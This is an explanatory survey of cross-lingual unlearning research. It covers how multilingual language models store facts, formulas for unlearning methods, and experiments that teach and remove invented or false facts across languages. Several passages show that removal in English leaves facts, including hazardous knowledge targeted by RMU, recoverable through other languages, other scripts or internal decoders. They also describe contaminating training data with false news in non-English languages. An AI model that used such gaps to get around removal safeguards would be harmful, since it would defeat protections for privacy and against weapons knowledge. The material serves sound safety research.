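# Cross-lingual unlearning experiments and how multilingual language models store facts

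## Shared facts, separate copies and what a removal experiment can test

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained to predict text in many languages, and it learns facts about the world in the process. Unlearning is the attempt to remove some of those facts, through further training or direct changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers have used it for personal information that privacy law lets people have deleted, for copyrighted text, and for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Most of this work uses only English. In cross-lingual unlearning experiments, researchers remove a fact in one language and then test whether the model still gives it in another. These experiments have practical value because a removal that works only in English offers little protection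 against a user who writes in Turkish. They also bear on the more basic question of how a multilingual model stores a fact.

*AfriQA* (Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2023), a collection of more than 12,000 questions in ten African languages, includes the Hausa question "Jahohi nawa ne a kasar Malaysia?" ("How many states are there in Malaysia?"). The answer is 13 in any language. A model that answers correctly in both Hausa and English may have used the same internal record twice, or two separate records that agree.

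### Three hypotheses about storage

Under the shared storage hypothesis, the model holds one record of a fact and uses it to answer questions in every language. Under the separate copies hypothesis, the model learns the fact once from English text and again from Hausa text, and uses each record only for its own language. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, describe these as the two ends of a range. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) treats separate copies as the worst case of redundancy, in which the model learns the same structure independently each time and English text about a fact does not help it learn that fact in Hausa. Such copies can form, as controlled training runs in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) produced models with language-specific representations of the same facts.

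A shared core with language-specific parts is a middle position between shared facts and separate copies. Lizzo and Heck (2026) argue for this kind of structure in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. When they deleted directions in the weights that several languages had in common, the model got worse in every language, whereas deleting directions particular to one language mainly affected that language.

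In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) looked at which neurons in multilingual BERT, a small model of an older type, responded to an incomplete sentence about where William Pitt the Younger worked. English and German produced similar patterns of activity, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. If activity is a fair guide to storage, some languages in a model can share a copy of a fact while others have separate copies.

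Comparing a model's answers across languages will not show whether it stores a fact once or separately for each language. Ifergan and colleagues point out that a shared record should produce consistent answers, but separate records can too. Inconsistent answers don't settle the question either, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Researchers therefore change the fact in one language and test what happens in the others.

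### Record, path and output

Much of the disagreement over unlearning results comes from the ambiguity of the phrase "where a fact lives." It can refer to the record, meaning the weights that hold the association between Malaysia and 13; the path, meaning the processing that leads from a particular question to that record; or the output, meaning the step that turns the retrieved information into words in the answer language.

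Studies of how models recall facts give these distinctions some support. Current language models are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) starts from an account of English models in which recall takes three steps. Early layers enrich the subject, here "Malaysia", with its attributes. Information about the subject and the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, and later layers extract the answer there. To find which steps depend on language, Fierro and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it while the model processed a prompt in another language. The transplanted state still worked on the foreign-language subject. They conclude that the representations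 of subject and relation are largely independent of language, but that extraction depends on it.

That study used only facts that the models already answered correctly. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) also looked at failures. They asked LLaMA2, in Chinese, for the capital of Canada, and converted the model's intermediate states into words layer by layer. The middle layers yielded "Ottawa", in English, but the final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto. The model had stored and recalled the fact correctly, and the error arose at the output step. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu and Eickhoff (2025) report this kind of error and another, in which a question in a language other than English doesn't properly engage the recall mechanism that serves English. Steering the model's internal states to correct both errors raised recall in the weakest language by more than 35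 percent.

A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has not stored a fact, even within one language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model can answer several differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them.

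The boundaries between record, path and output are not sharp. Fierro and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers, which researchers usually associate with storage, also help to extract the answer. The output step matters little when the answer is "13", but more when the answer is a name with different forms in different scripts. The distinction is still important because the three storage hypotheses concern the record, while an unlearning procedure may act on the record, the path or the output.

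### How unlearning works

An unlearning experiment divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the facts to remove, and a retain set, which holds the facts to keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one trained without the forget set. When the dataset is small, researchers can build that comparison model, here called the retain-only model, by training only on the retain set. It shows how a model behaves when it has never learned the facts, including how often it guesses the right answer. Retraining a full-scale model from scratch usually costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper methods.

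The common methods are easiest to compare as formulas. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a dataset $D$:

$$L(D,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent runs this process backwards on the forget set $D_F$. It minimizes

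$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L(D_F,\theta),$$

which makes the correct answers less and less likely. Nothing in the formula tells the model to stop, or to keep anything else intact. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the usual consequence as catastrophic collapse: the model soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish. Gradient difference adds a counterweight by training on the retain set $D_R$ at the same time:

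$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L(D_F,\theta) + L(D_R,\theta)$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, deals with the missing brake. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

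Differentiating this loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same step. Once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the multiplier at $\beta = 1$ is about 0.02, so the example barely changes the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers often add a retain term here too.

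A different approach gives the model something to say in place of the fact. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each forget question comes with a preferred response $y^+$, such as "I don't know", and a rejected response $y^-$, the true answer:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

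Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dropping the term for $y^+$ leaves NPO, apart from a constant factor. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO as its main method and adds a weighted retain loss. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO was unstable and instead uses ordinary training with the answers swapped, minimizing $L(D_R,\theta) + L(D_F^{\text{idk}},\theta)$, where $D_F^{\text{idk}}$ pairs each forget question with some version of "I don't know". Both methods train the model to refuse. Nothing in particular would make a retain-only model refuse, and it may well guess, so a model that declines every forget question does not quite match the standard that defines unlearning.

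Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and so changes its answer probabilities indirectly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a form in which training pushes the activations for forget text towards a fixed random vector and keeps the activations for retain text close to those of the original model. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. If the forget text is all in English, the effect carries over to Hausa only to the extent that Hausa text on the same subject produces similar activations.

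Every objective here except RMU's depends only on answer probabilities. The formulas reward a model for not producing the answer, whether or not the record is gone. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model can stop producing the answer while the record remains intact. A transformer's last step converts an internal state into one score per vocabulary token, then converts those scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the internal state along some direction changes every score equally, the state can carry the fact along that direction without any trace in the output.

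The proof shows only that this can happen. To see whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small decoders on the internal states of unlearned models and tested them on forget questions that the decoders had not been trained on. For one question whose answer was 2005, a model treated with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder on its 28th layer produced 2005. They found substantial leakage of this kind on three benchmarks, and models treated with RMU also leaked.

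Suppression usually means blocking the output of a fact that remains in the model, while erasure means removing the fact. Whether a method counts as suppression or erasure depends on the test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies NPO and RMU as erasure because no prompt, password or trigger brings the answers back while the weights stay fixed, though it concedes that light further training can restore some of them. By the stricter standard of Reisizadeh and colleagues, the same methods suppress. The stricter standard is the relevant one for questions about storage, because a fact that a decoder can still read is still stored in the model.

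### TOFU and the teach, remove, query design

The Malaysian example is poorly suited to experiments because nobody outside the developer, and perhaps nobody inside, knows how often the fact appeared in a model's training data or in which languages. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem with TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs on matters such as birthplace, parents' occupations and books, for a total of 4,000 pairs. A model first learns all the authors through fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them and keep the rest. Since the authors appear nowhere else, making a retain-only model takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the original model on the retained authors.

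TOFU's measure of forgetting relies on that comparison. For each forget question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one. A statistical test then asks whether these ratios have the same distribution in the unlearned model as in the retain-only model. The p-value is the forget quality, so a high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models. None of the four methods they tried reached even 0.05 on the easiest task, forgetting two authors. A test on only 40 questions is not especially sensitive, so failing it is stronger evidence that the unlearned models differ from the retain-only model.

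Invented facts also let researchers choose the language at each stage. They teach a model the facts in one language (the taught language), unlearn them with examples in another (the removal language), and ask about them in a third (the query language). Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and tested every combination of these languages and English, for a total of 125 settings per model. Lizzo and Heck used English, Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, plus Chinese and Hindi in Latin letters. Unlearning transfer is the loss of a fact in languages that were not used to remove it. Using invented facts makes these experiments somewhat less realistic, because a model learns TOFU facts late in training from a handful of uniform examples and might not store them the way it stores facts learned over months of pretraining.

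### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and neither study includes Hausa. A model learns a set of made-up facts in English and Hausa. Before removal, it recalls 90% of them in English and 80% in Hausa. A retain-only model gets 5% in either language by guessing. Researchers then unlearn the facts with English examples, and English recall drops to 5%, so the removal looks perfect if they test only in English.

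Suppose that Hausa recall stays at 80%. Residual access, the recall that remains beyond the retain-only level, is then zero in English and 75 percentage points in Hausa. Separate copies and a single shared record explain this result equally well. With separate copies, the procedure could have destroyed the English copy and left the Hausa one intact. With a shared record, it could have blocked only the English output or cut the path from English questions to the record. The result does rule out a shared record that the procedure erased.

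Now suppose that Hausa recall falls to 5% along with English. This could mean that both languages used one record and that it has gone, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is general damage, since after a catastrophic collapse a model answers nothing correctly in any language, however it stored the facts. The other is that training towards "I don't know" may have taught the model to refuse whenever a particular author's name comes up. Because a name often looks much the same in English and Hausa, the refusal would carry over to Hausa even if the two languages had separate records and both were intact.

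A fall to an intermediate level, say 40%, might suggest that each fact has a shared core with language-specific parts. It would also result if half the facts had shared records and the other half had separate copies, so an average over facts cannot distinguish the two.

The table gives the Hausa recall that each hypothesis predicts, depending on what the English removal did to the model.

| What the English removal did | One shared record | A copy per language | Shared core with language-specific parts |
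|---|---|---|---|
| Erased the record that English questions use | Falls to about 5% | Stays near 80% | Falls if the core goes; stays near 80% if only the English part goes |
| Blocked the English path or the English output | Stays near 80% | Stays near 80% | Stays near 80% |
| Blocked the answer in every language | Falls to about 5% | Falls to about 5% | Falls to about 5% |
| Damaged the model generally | Falls, and so does recall of retained facts | Falls, and so does recall of retained facts | Falls, and so does recall of retained facts |

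The hypotheses predict different results only in the top row. An experiment is therefore informative about storage only if the removal erased something, and this needs separate evidence, especially since Xiang and colleagues found that facts can often be recovered after removal. General damage is the easiest alternative to check for, provided that the retain questions are in Hausa as well as English. Blocking is harder to detect. One approach is to ask in English and request the answer in Hausa. If the model gives the fact, a record that English questions can reach has survived, and the result belongs in one of the rows on blocking. If the model doesn't give the fact, that is much weaker evidence, since another prompt or a better decoder might have recovered it.

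The reasoning also depends on which languages the facts are taught in. The example assumed teaching in both languages, so the model could form two copies. If the facts had been taught only in English, there would be no Hausa text from which to learn a second copy, and any Hausa recall above the retain-only level would suggest, even before a removal, that the two languages share something. But that recall may be low from the start, leaving little for a removal to reduce.

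## Facts taught in one language and removed in another

Teaching a model facts in only one language is the cleanest way to test whether unlearning transfers between languages, because the model cannot have learned a second copy from another language. Recall in other languages may be low from the start, so researchers can remove the facts in another language and test recall in the taught one, where it was high before the removal.

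### Five languages in every combination

Xiang and colleagues ran this test on two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma2-9B. They taught each model about TOFU's invented authors in one language, then removed two of those authors (40 questions) using each of the five languages in turn. The choice of languages helps distinguish the effects of script from those of ancestry. German shares both the Latin script and the Indo-European family with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. They repeated each Qwen removal with five random choices of authors, but ran each Gemma removal only once.

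A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 by judging whether it and the true answer imply each other. The table shows Qwen's score on the forget set when the question was in the taught language, followed by the change in points after removal in each language. The removal method was DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

| Taught language | Score before removal | English removal | Chinese removal | German removal | Russian removal | Turkish removal |
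|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

When facts were removed in the language they were taught in, the score fell to 5 points or lower. For facts taught in English, removal in English lowered the score by 90 points, and removal in any other language lowered it by at most 17. Removal in other languages affected facts taught in Turkish far more. Training the model not to answer English questions about these facts lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, from 99 to 44, even though it had scored only 11 on them in English. No removal in another language lowered the score for facts taught in Chinese.

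General damage does not explain the Turkish result, because Turkish recall of the retained authors fell by only 2 points after the English removal. Some of the smaller entries in the table are less certain. For example, the 16-point drop in English after the Turkish removal has a margin of error of 13 points.

### What an untaught model would score

Xiang and colleagues also asked questions in languages other than the taught one, but these results are much harder to interpret. Before any removal, Qwen scored between 4 and 16 on such questions. Removal in English lowered the score for facts taught in German from 16 to 3 when the questions were in English. It is unclear whether this counts as forgetting, because there is no figure on the same scale for what the model would have scored without any teaching.

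The only check on untaught models measured word overlap in English. Before the models had learned anything about the authors, Qwen's answers matched 44% of the true answers' wording and Gemma's matched 37%. Much of this overlap presumably comes from words that any sensible answer repeats, such as the author's name. These figures can't be converted into scores on the other scale, but they show that an untaught model can look partly right.

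The scores also suggest that the model was guessing. Qwen scored 15, 14, 16 and 11 on Russian questions after learning the facts in English, Chinese, German and Turkish respectively. If it were drawing on knowledge from those languages to answer in Russian, the taught language would probably matter more. A refusal scores close to zero, so a fall from 16 to 3 may only mean that the model stopped guessing and began declining to answer. The scores on retained facts offer some support for this. When Qwen had learned about the authors in Turkish, removal in English cut its English score on the retained authors from 11 to 4, perhaps because it had become more likely to decline English questions about any author.

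Gemma provides firmer evidence because it carried much more knowledge across languages. Facts taught only in English scored 97 in English and 86 in German, and removing them in English then cut the German score by 73 points. No German text had stated these facts, so the German answers depended on something the model had learned from English. Removing the facts in English either destroyed that or made it unreachable. Single runs on 40 questions are noisy, though. In the same model, removing facts in German raised the Chinese score by 20 points, for no obvious reason.

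### Reaching a fact without being able to state it

Removing a fact in English can disable it even when the model could not state it in English. To investigate why, Xiang and colleagues kept the question in one language and told Qwen to answer in the language in which the fact was taught. This raised the score on English questions by 33 points for facts taught in Turkish, and the score on German questions by 61 points for facts taught in English. For many questions, the model had therefore retrieved the fact but failed at the output step. Removal in English could then interfere with processing that the model also used for Turkish questions, even if it answered poorly in English.

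If this account is right, removal should also work better in languages whose questions reach the fact more often. The Turkish results fit fairly well. Asking for a Turkish answer added 33 points for English questions, 22 for German, 17 for Russian and 11 for Chinese, while removal in those languages lowered scores by 55, 29, 16 and 17 points. Across all language pairs, the correlation between gains and losses was only moderate, at 0.50. The largest gain was 61 points, for German questions about English facts, yet removal in German lowered the English score by just 17 points. Access to the fact seems to help removal spread but does not guarantee it. Xiang and colleagues suspect that removal acts mostly on the later stages that produce words, and their analysis of the model's layers also supports this.

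### Script, language family and pretraining share

Xiang and colleagues conclude that sharing a script and sharing a language family both strengthen unlearning transfer. In the Qwen table, script appears to matter more. Removing facts in English lowered scores by 55 points in Turkish, which shares only the script with English, and by 10 in Russian, which shares only the family. German shares both and lost 41 points, so sharing a family did not visibly add to the effect of script. But each combination has only one language, so anything peculiar to Turkish would look like an effect of script.

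The script effect could also come from refusals triggered by authors' names, as in the Hausa example. English, German and Turkish texts usually spell a name the same way, but Russian and Chinese texts transliterate it.

The other removal methods offer a partial test, since neither NPO nor gradient ascent trains the model to refuse. The next table shows the drop, in points, for each taught language after removal in English.

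| Taught language | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, NPO | Gemma, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −41 | −79 | −54 | −85 |
| Turkish | −55 | −83 | −60 | −79 |
| Russian | −10 | −60 | −56 | −72 |
| Chinese | 0 | −42 | −54 | −79 |

With DPO, both models lost more in the two Latin-script languages than in Russian or Chinese. With NPO, the four losses are within 6 points of each other, and the gap is also small with gradient ascent. English removal transfers under all three methods, and Xiang and colleagues describe the patterns as broadly consistent across them. But the extra loss in languages that share English's script largely disappears without refusal training, as the name explanation predicts. The evidence is thin because these are single runs. The reported scores on retained facts cover only Qwen with DPO, so general damage could account for some of the large losses under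 gradient ascent.

Even with DPO, names cannot fully explain why removing facts in one language affects others. Removing them in English lowered Gemma's score by 60 points in Russian and 42 in Chinese, where the author's name normally looks quite different.

The third factor is how much of a language the model saw in pretraining. Xiang and colleagues report that removal in English and Chinese, the two languages with the most pretraining text, tends to transfer more strongly than removal in the other three. The Qwen table supports this for English but not for Chinese. Removal in English lowered scores by about 27 points on average across the other four taught languages, compared with 14 for German, 9 for Russian, 8 for Chinese and 5 for Turkish. A large share of the pretraining data may help removal transfer, but the figures could equally reflect something specific to English, such as many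 models doing much of their intermediate processing in it.

Transliteration isolates script better because it changes the letters and keeps the language. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, removed TOFU facts from Llama 3 in English by subtracting directions from its weights, then applied TOFU's statistical test in Hindi. They count a p-value above 0.1 as successful forgetting. The model passed in Hindi written with Latin letters (0.174) and failed in Devanagari, Hindi's usual script (0.040). Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, likewise passed in Chinese written in pinyin (0.153) and failed in Chinese characters (0.046). When the facts were removed in Hindi and the test was in English, Llama 3 failed after removal in Devanagari but narrowly passed after removal in romanized Hindi.

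Lizzo and Heck take this as evidence that some part of a fact's representation is tied to its script. They may be right, but they do not say which language the models learned the facts in, so the models could instead have stored separate copies. The p-values also do not measure how much of the fact remains.

### From five languages to 174

A larger benchmark, from September 2026, applies the single-language design to 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them low-resource. Its developers translated TOFU and taught it to three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, in 27 languages each. This produced 81 models, each taught the facts in one language. The developers then removed the facts about a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors from every model with three methods: gradient difference, RMU and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO without the frozen reference copy.

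The benchmark also supplies what the five-language experiment lacks, a retain-only model to match each taught model. This allows its developers to define residual access as a fraction:

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Here $p$ is the likelihood a model assigns to the correct answer. The subscript $FT$ stands for the taught model before removal, $U$ for the same model after removal, and $O$ for the retain-only model. The denominator is what the model gained from being taught these facts, and $R$ is the share of that gain that remains after removal. A value of 1 means the removal had no effect, and 0 means the model is back at the retain-only level. $R$ is negative if the model is less likely to give the answer than the retain-only model, which never learned it.

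The fraction is unstable when the model gained little from being taught, so the developers calculate it only where the taught model's likelihood is at least 0.10 and exceeds the retain-only level by at least 0.05.

Before removing any facts, the benchmark's developers measured how well facts taught in one language transferred to others. Teaching raised the likelihood of the correct answer by 0.82 on average when both question and answer were in the taught language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was translated, and 0.09 when the answer was translated too. This matches Qwen2.5's behavior when told to answer in the taught language, and it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in producing the answer in a new language.

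The figure of 0.47 probably overstates the models' performance somewhat. To calculate an answer's likelihood, researchers feed the model the correct answer word by word and check how well it predicts each next word. When the answer stays in the taught language, those words come from a sentence the model trained on. After the first few, it may continue from memory even if the question did not lead it to the fact.

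English questions were the most effective in all three models, with gains of about 0.64 to 0.66 when the answer stayed in the taught language. But facts taught in Spanish spread most widely to other languages in every model, while English ranked between sixth and tenth out of 21 as a teaching language.

### What remained after removal

Unlearning left some facts accessible in languages that a developer might not think to check. For each unlearned model, the benchmark's developers found the language, other than the taught one, with the highest residual access when question and answer were both in that language. Residual access in these languages ranged from 26% to 75%. Each figure is the highest of dozens of noisy values, so it exaggerates the typical result. The maximum is still the relevant figure for security, because someone trying to recover a fact can also try many languages.

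The language in which removal worked worst depended on the method. After RMU, it was Russian for 27 of the 70 models in this comparison and English for another 10. After SimNPO, no language was worst for more than five models, and the most frequent were Kannada, North Levantine Arabic and Kamba, a language of Kenya. Gradient difference brought every eligible language down to the retain-only level or below it in 12 of the 70 models, while RMU and SimNPO did so in none. This could mean that gradient difference removed the facts more thoroughly, or that it made those models worse at answering in general.

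Languages that gained the most from teaching also tended to lose the most from removal. When only the question was translated, the typical rank correlation between gain and loss was between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the model and method. When the answer was translated too, it was between 0.35 and 0.90. The developers point out that some of this correlation is automatic, because the taught model's score is used to calculate both gain and loss. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if removal spreads along the same connections between languages as learning does.

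The sharpest contrast comes from a test of Hindi written in two scripts. The developers wrote the questions in either Devanagari or Latin letters and kept the answers in Devanagari. Removal was far more effective when the test questions used the same script as the removal examples, by 6.05 units of negative log-likelihood for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU. On the usual natural-log scale, a difference of 6.05 is a factor of about 400 in the likelihood of the answer.

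Removal with romanized questions had little effect on native-script questions, where the likelihood of the correct answer fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. If a retain-only model's likelihood were near zero, residual access would be 0.955/0.984, or 97%. If it were 0.5, residual access would still be 0.455/0.484, or 94%.

Rewording a question within English had a milder effect. The benchmark includes 25 types of paraphrase, such as a change of verb form or word order, and its developers compared them in pairs on the same questions. After removal with SimNPO, questions reworded with a different modal verb ranked highest, with a higher likelihood of the correct answer in 68% of comparisons. The figure was 78% before removal, and the two types ranked next had also ranked above the remaining types beforehand. The wordings that worked best before removal therefore mostly continued to work best after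 it. Only 28 questions allowed a modal-verb paraphrase, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### Paths and copies

When Qwen2.5 learned the facts in Chinese, removal in English did not affect its Chinese recall. The removal failed to transfer even though the model had no separate English copy of the facts to destroy. The English examples must have changed something else, such as the path from English questions to the facts or the tendency to refuse in English.

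The Hindi test supports the same reading. The answers were in Devanagari in every condition and only the form of the question changed, so the output language cannot explain the difference between the two scripts. After removal in romanized Hindi, the fact was hard to retrieve with romanized questions, but native-script questions still retrieved it almost perfectly. The fact was still stored, and the removal had mostly blocked one way of retrieving it.

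When removal transfers between languages, it is evidence against the model storing a strictly separate copy of each fact for each language. Gemma answered German questions using facts it had been taught only in English, and it lost most of those answers when the facts were removed in English. The two languages must share at least part of what the model uses to recall a fact, whether that is the stored fact itself or a path that leads to it.

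Experiments that teach a fact in only one language cannot show what happens when a model is trained on the same fact in two languages. Training in the second language might strengthen one shared record or form a second one.

### Choosing the languages for a removal

If removal mainly blocks access to a fact from the languages used, removing it in more languages should help. Work on the 174-language benchmark tested this with models that had learned the facts in six languages at once. After removal in English alone, 55% of answers still revealed the whole fact. Removal in all six languages reduced this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%. With the best sets of three languages, 20% of answers revealed the whole fact and 13% were gibberish.

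The three languages that work best individually for removing facts do not always work best together. English was the best single removal language in eight of nine combinations of model and language set. For Qwen3, the three best single languages in a set of Arabic, Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian and Spanish were English, Spanish and Chinese. Using those three together left 55% residual access in the other three languages, the worst result among the 20 possible trios in the developers' main grid. Using Arabic, Japanese and Spanish left 26%.

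Part of that gap comes from how the trios are scored. Each trio's score covers only the languages it leaves out, so a trio that omits Arabic, Japanese and Russian is tested on different languages from one that omits English, Russian and Chinese. When the developers judged Qwen3's written answers in all six languages, the model leaked the whole fact in 25.2% of cases with both the trio of individually strong languages and the trio picked by the developers' selection method.

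That method looks for the set of languages in which removing facts is likely to work best at removing them from the omitted languages too. It predicts this from harmless sample data and the model as it stands before removal, so it needs no trial removals. On new sets of facts in a group of mostly low-resource languages, it lowered average residual access in the omitted languages by 8% to 27% compared with the average trio of languages. In one test on Llama, however, reusing the trio that had worked best for an earlier removal cut residual access by 11 percentage points, against 4 for the new method. On real news documents, the improvement over the average trio was at most about 6%.

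## False news taught in a language other than English

Filters for training data often fail on text that isn't in English, so a corpus can be clean in English but contaminated in other languages. In *Every Language Counts*, Lu and Koehn (2024) simulated this by training models on true news in English and false news in one other language. They measured how far the false stories spread and then tried to remove them. The figures given here come from that 2024 version. The abstract of the final version, *Learn and Unlearn* (Lu and Koehn, 2025), reaches the same conclusions.

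### A corpus cleaned only in English

Lu and Koehn took 100 English news articles and inserted a false passage into a copy of each. An article about an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, for example, gained a paragraph about subliminal messages hidden in the artworks. GPT-4 then rewrote each true article 100 times and each false one 20 times, which gave 10,000 true texts and 2,000 false ones. A translation model translated the false texts into four high-resource languages (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four low-resource languages (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). The true texts stayed in English.

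They used these texts to train nine versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, one for each language of the false news, including English. They also trained each version on 1,000 English question-answer pairs about the true news. A tenth version, trained only on true news, serves as the retain-only model.

The test consisted of 100 questions about the false passages, asked in all nine languages. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained the false information. Human reviewers checked ten answers for each combination of model and question language and found no statistical difference from GPT-4's verdicts. Although the questions were leading (one asked what controversial discovery people had made about the artworks), the retain-only model gave almost no false answers. Guessing therefore contributes very little to the counts, so they are easier to interpret than Xiang and colleagues' scores in languages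 other than the taught one.

The design may make it easier than usual for a false story to transfer between languages. Each false text repeats the true article and adds a passage to it, so a model that read the Hausa version also read about the same exhibition in English, which could help it connect the two. A false story that appears only in Hausa, about events that no English text describes, might transfer less.

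### How far the stories spread

Every model gave more false answers in the taught language than in any other, at least 60 out of 100. The count often exceeded 40 when both the taught language and the query language were high-resource, and was typically above 20 when either was low-resource. Stories taught in English spread the most to other languages. A model that stored a strictly separate copy of each fact for each language could not produce this pattern, since each model read the false stories in only one language.

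The results for Hausa are much closer to what separate storage would produce. The model taught in Hausa gave 82 false answers to Hausa questions and, according to Lu and Koehn, at most 11 in any other language. But they also report that English questions drew at least 20 false answers whichever language the model was taught in. These statements cannot both be true, since English is one of the other languages. The model could state in English only about one in seven of the false stories it could state in Hausa if the figure is 11, or about one in four if it is 20.

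Lu and Koehn also measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text and equals 1 when every prediction is perfect. The model taught in Armenian had nearly memorized the Armenian versions of the false articles. Its perplexity on them was 1.09, compared with 3.43 for the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3. On the English versions, its perplexity was 3.30, compared with 3.92 for the ordinary model, and even that small improvement could come from the true English articles, which share much of the false ones' content. The model taught in German showed the same contrast. The models thus memorized the wording almost entirely in the language they were taught in, though some knowledge of the story carried over to other languages.

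### Removing the stories

Lu and Koehn removed the false stories with gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. They varied the language of the false articles and kept the true ones in English. When the stories had been taught in English, removal in English eliminated 94% of false answers across the query languages. The next table shows the change in false answers for stories taught in other languages. Its last two columns exclude English and the taught language.

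| Removal language | English questions | Questions in the taught language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller fall, with some increases |
| Taught language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | No figure | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half taught language | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

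A developer who removed the stories in English and tested only in English would see a 90% reduction in false answers and might stop there. In the taught language, false answers fell by 55% early in training and then stopped falling, however long training continued. With that reduction, a model that started with 82 false answers would still give about 37. A shared core with language-specific parts would produce this partial loss, but it would also occur if English questions could access the records of only some stories.

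Removal in the taught language gives stronger evidence about storage. It eliminated almost all false answers in that language but left the English ones in place. The model could not have learned the false stories from English text, because no English text contained them. Its English answers depended on something it had learned from the taught language, such as German, and this survived a procedure that removed almost all the German answers. If the two languages had used one record and the procedure had erased it, the English answers would have disappeared too. Either the procedure blocked the German path to the record or the German output without erasing the record, or the original training had created something that English questions could reach independently.

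The 11% increase in false answers in English deserves less weight than the fact that they did not decrease. For a model that gave 30 false answers per 100 English questions before removal, the increase amounts to about three more, and Lu and Koehn give no margin of error.

Gemma behaved differently in the five-language experiment, where removing English facts in English also removed most of the German answers. The results are compatible if removal in English carries over to other languages more than removal in those languages does, as it generally did in that experiment. Lu and Koehn's 94% figure for stories taught in English is consistent with this.

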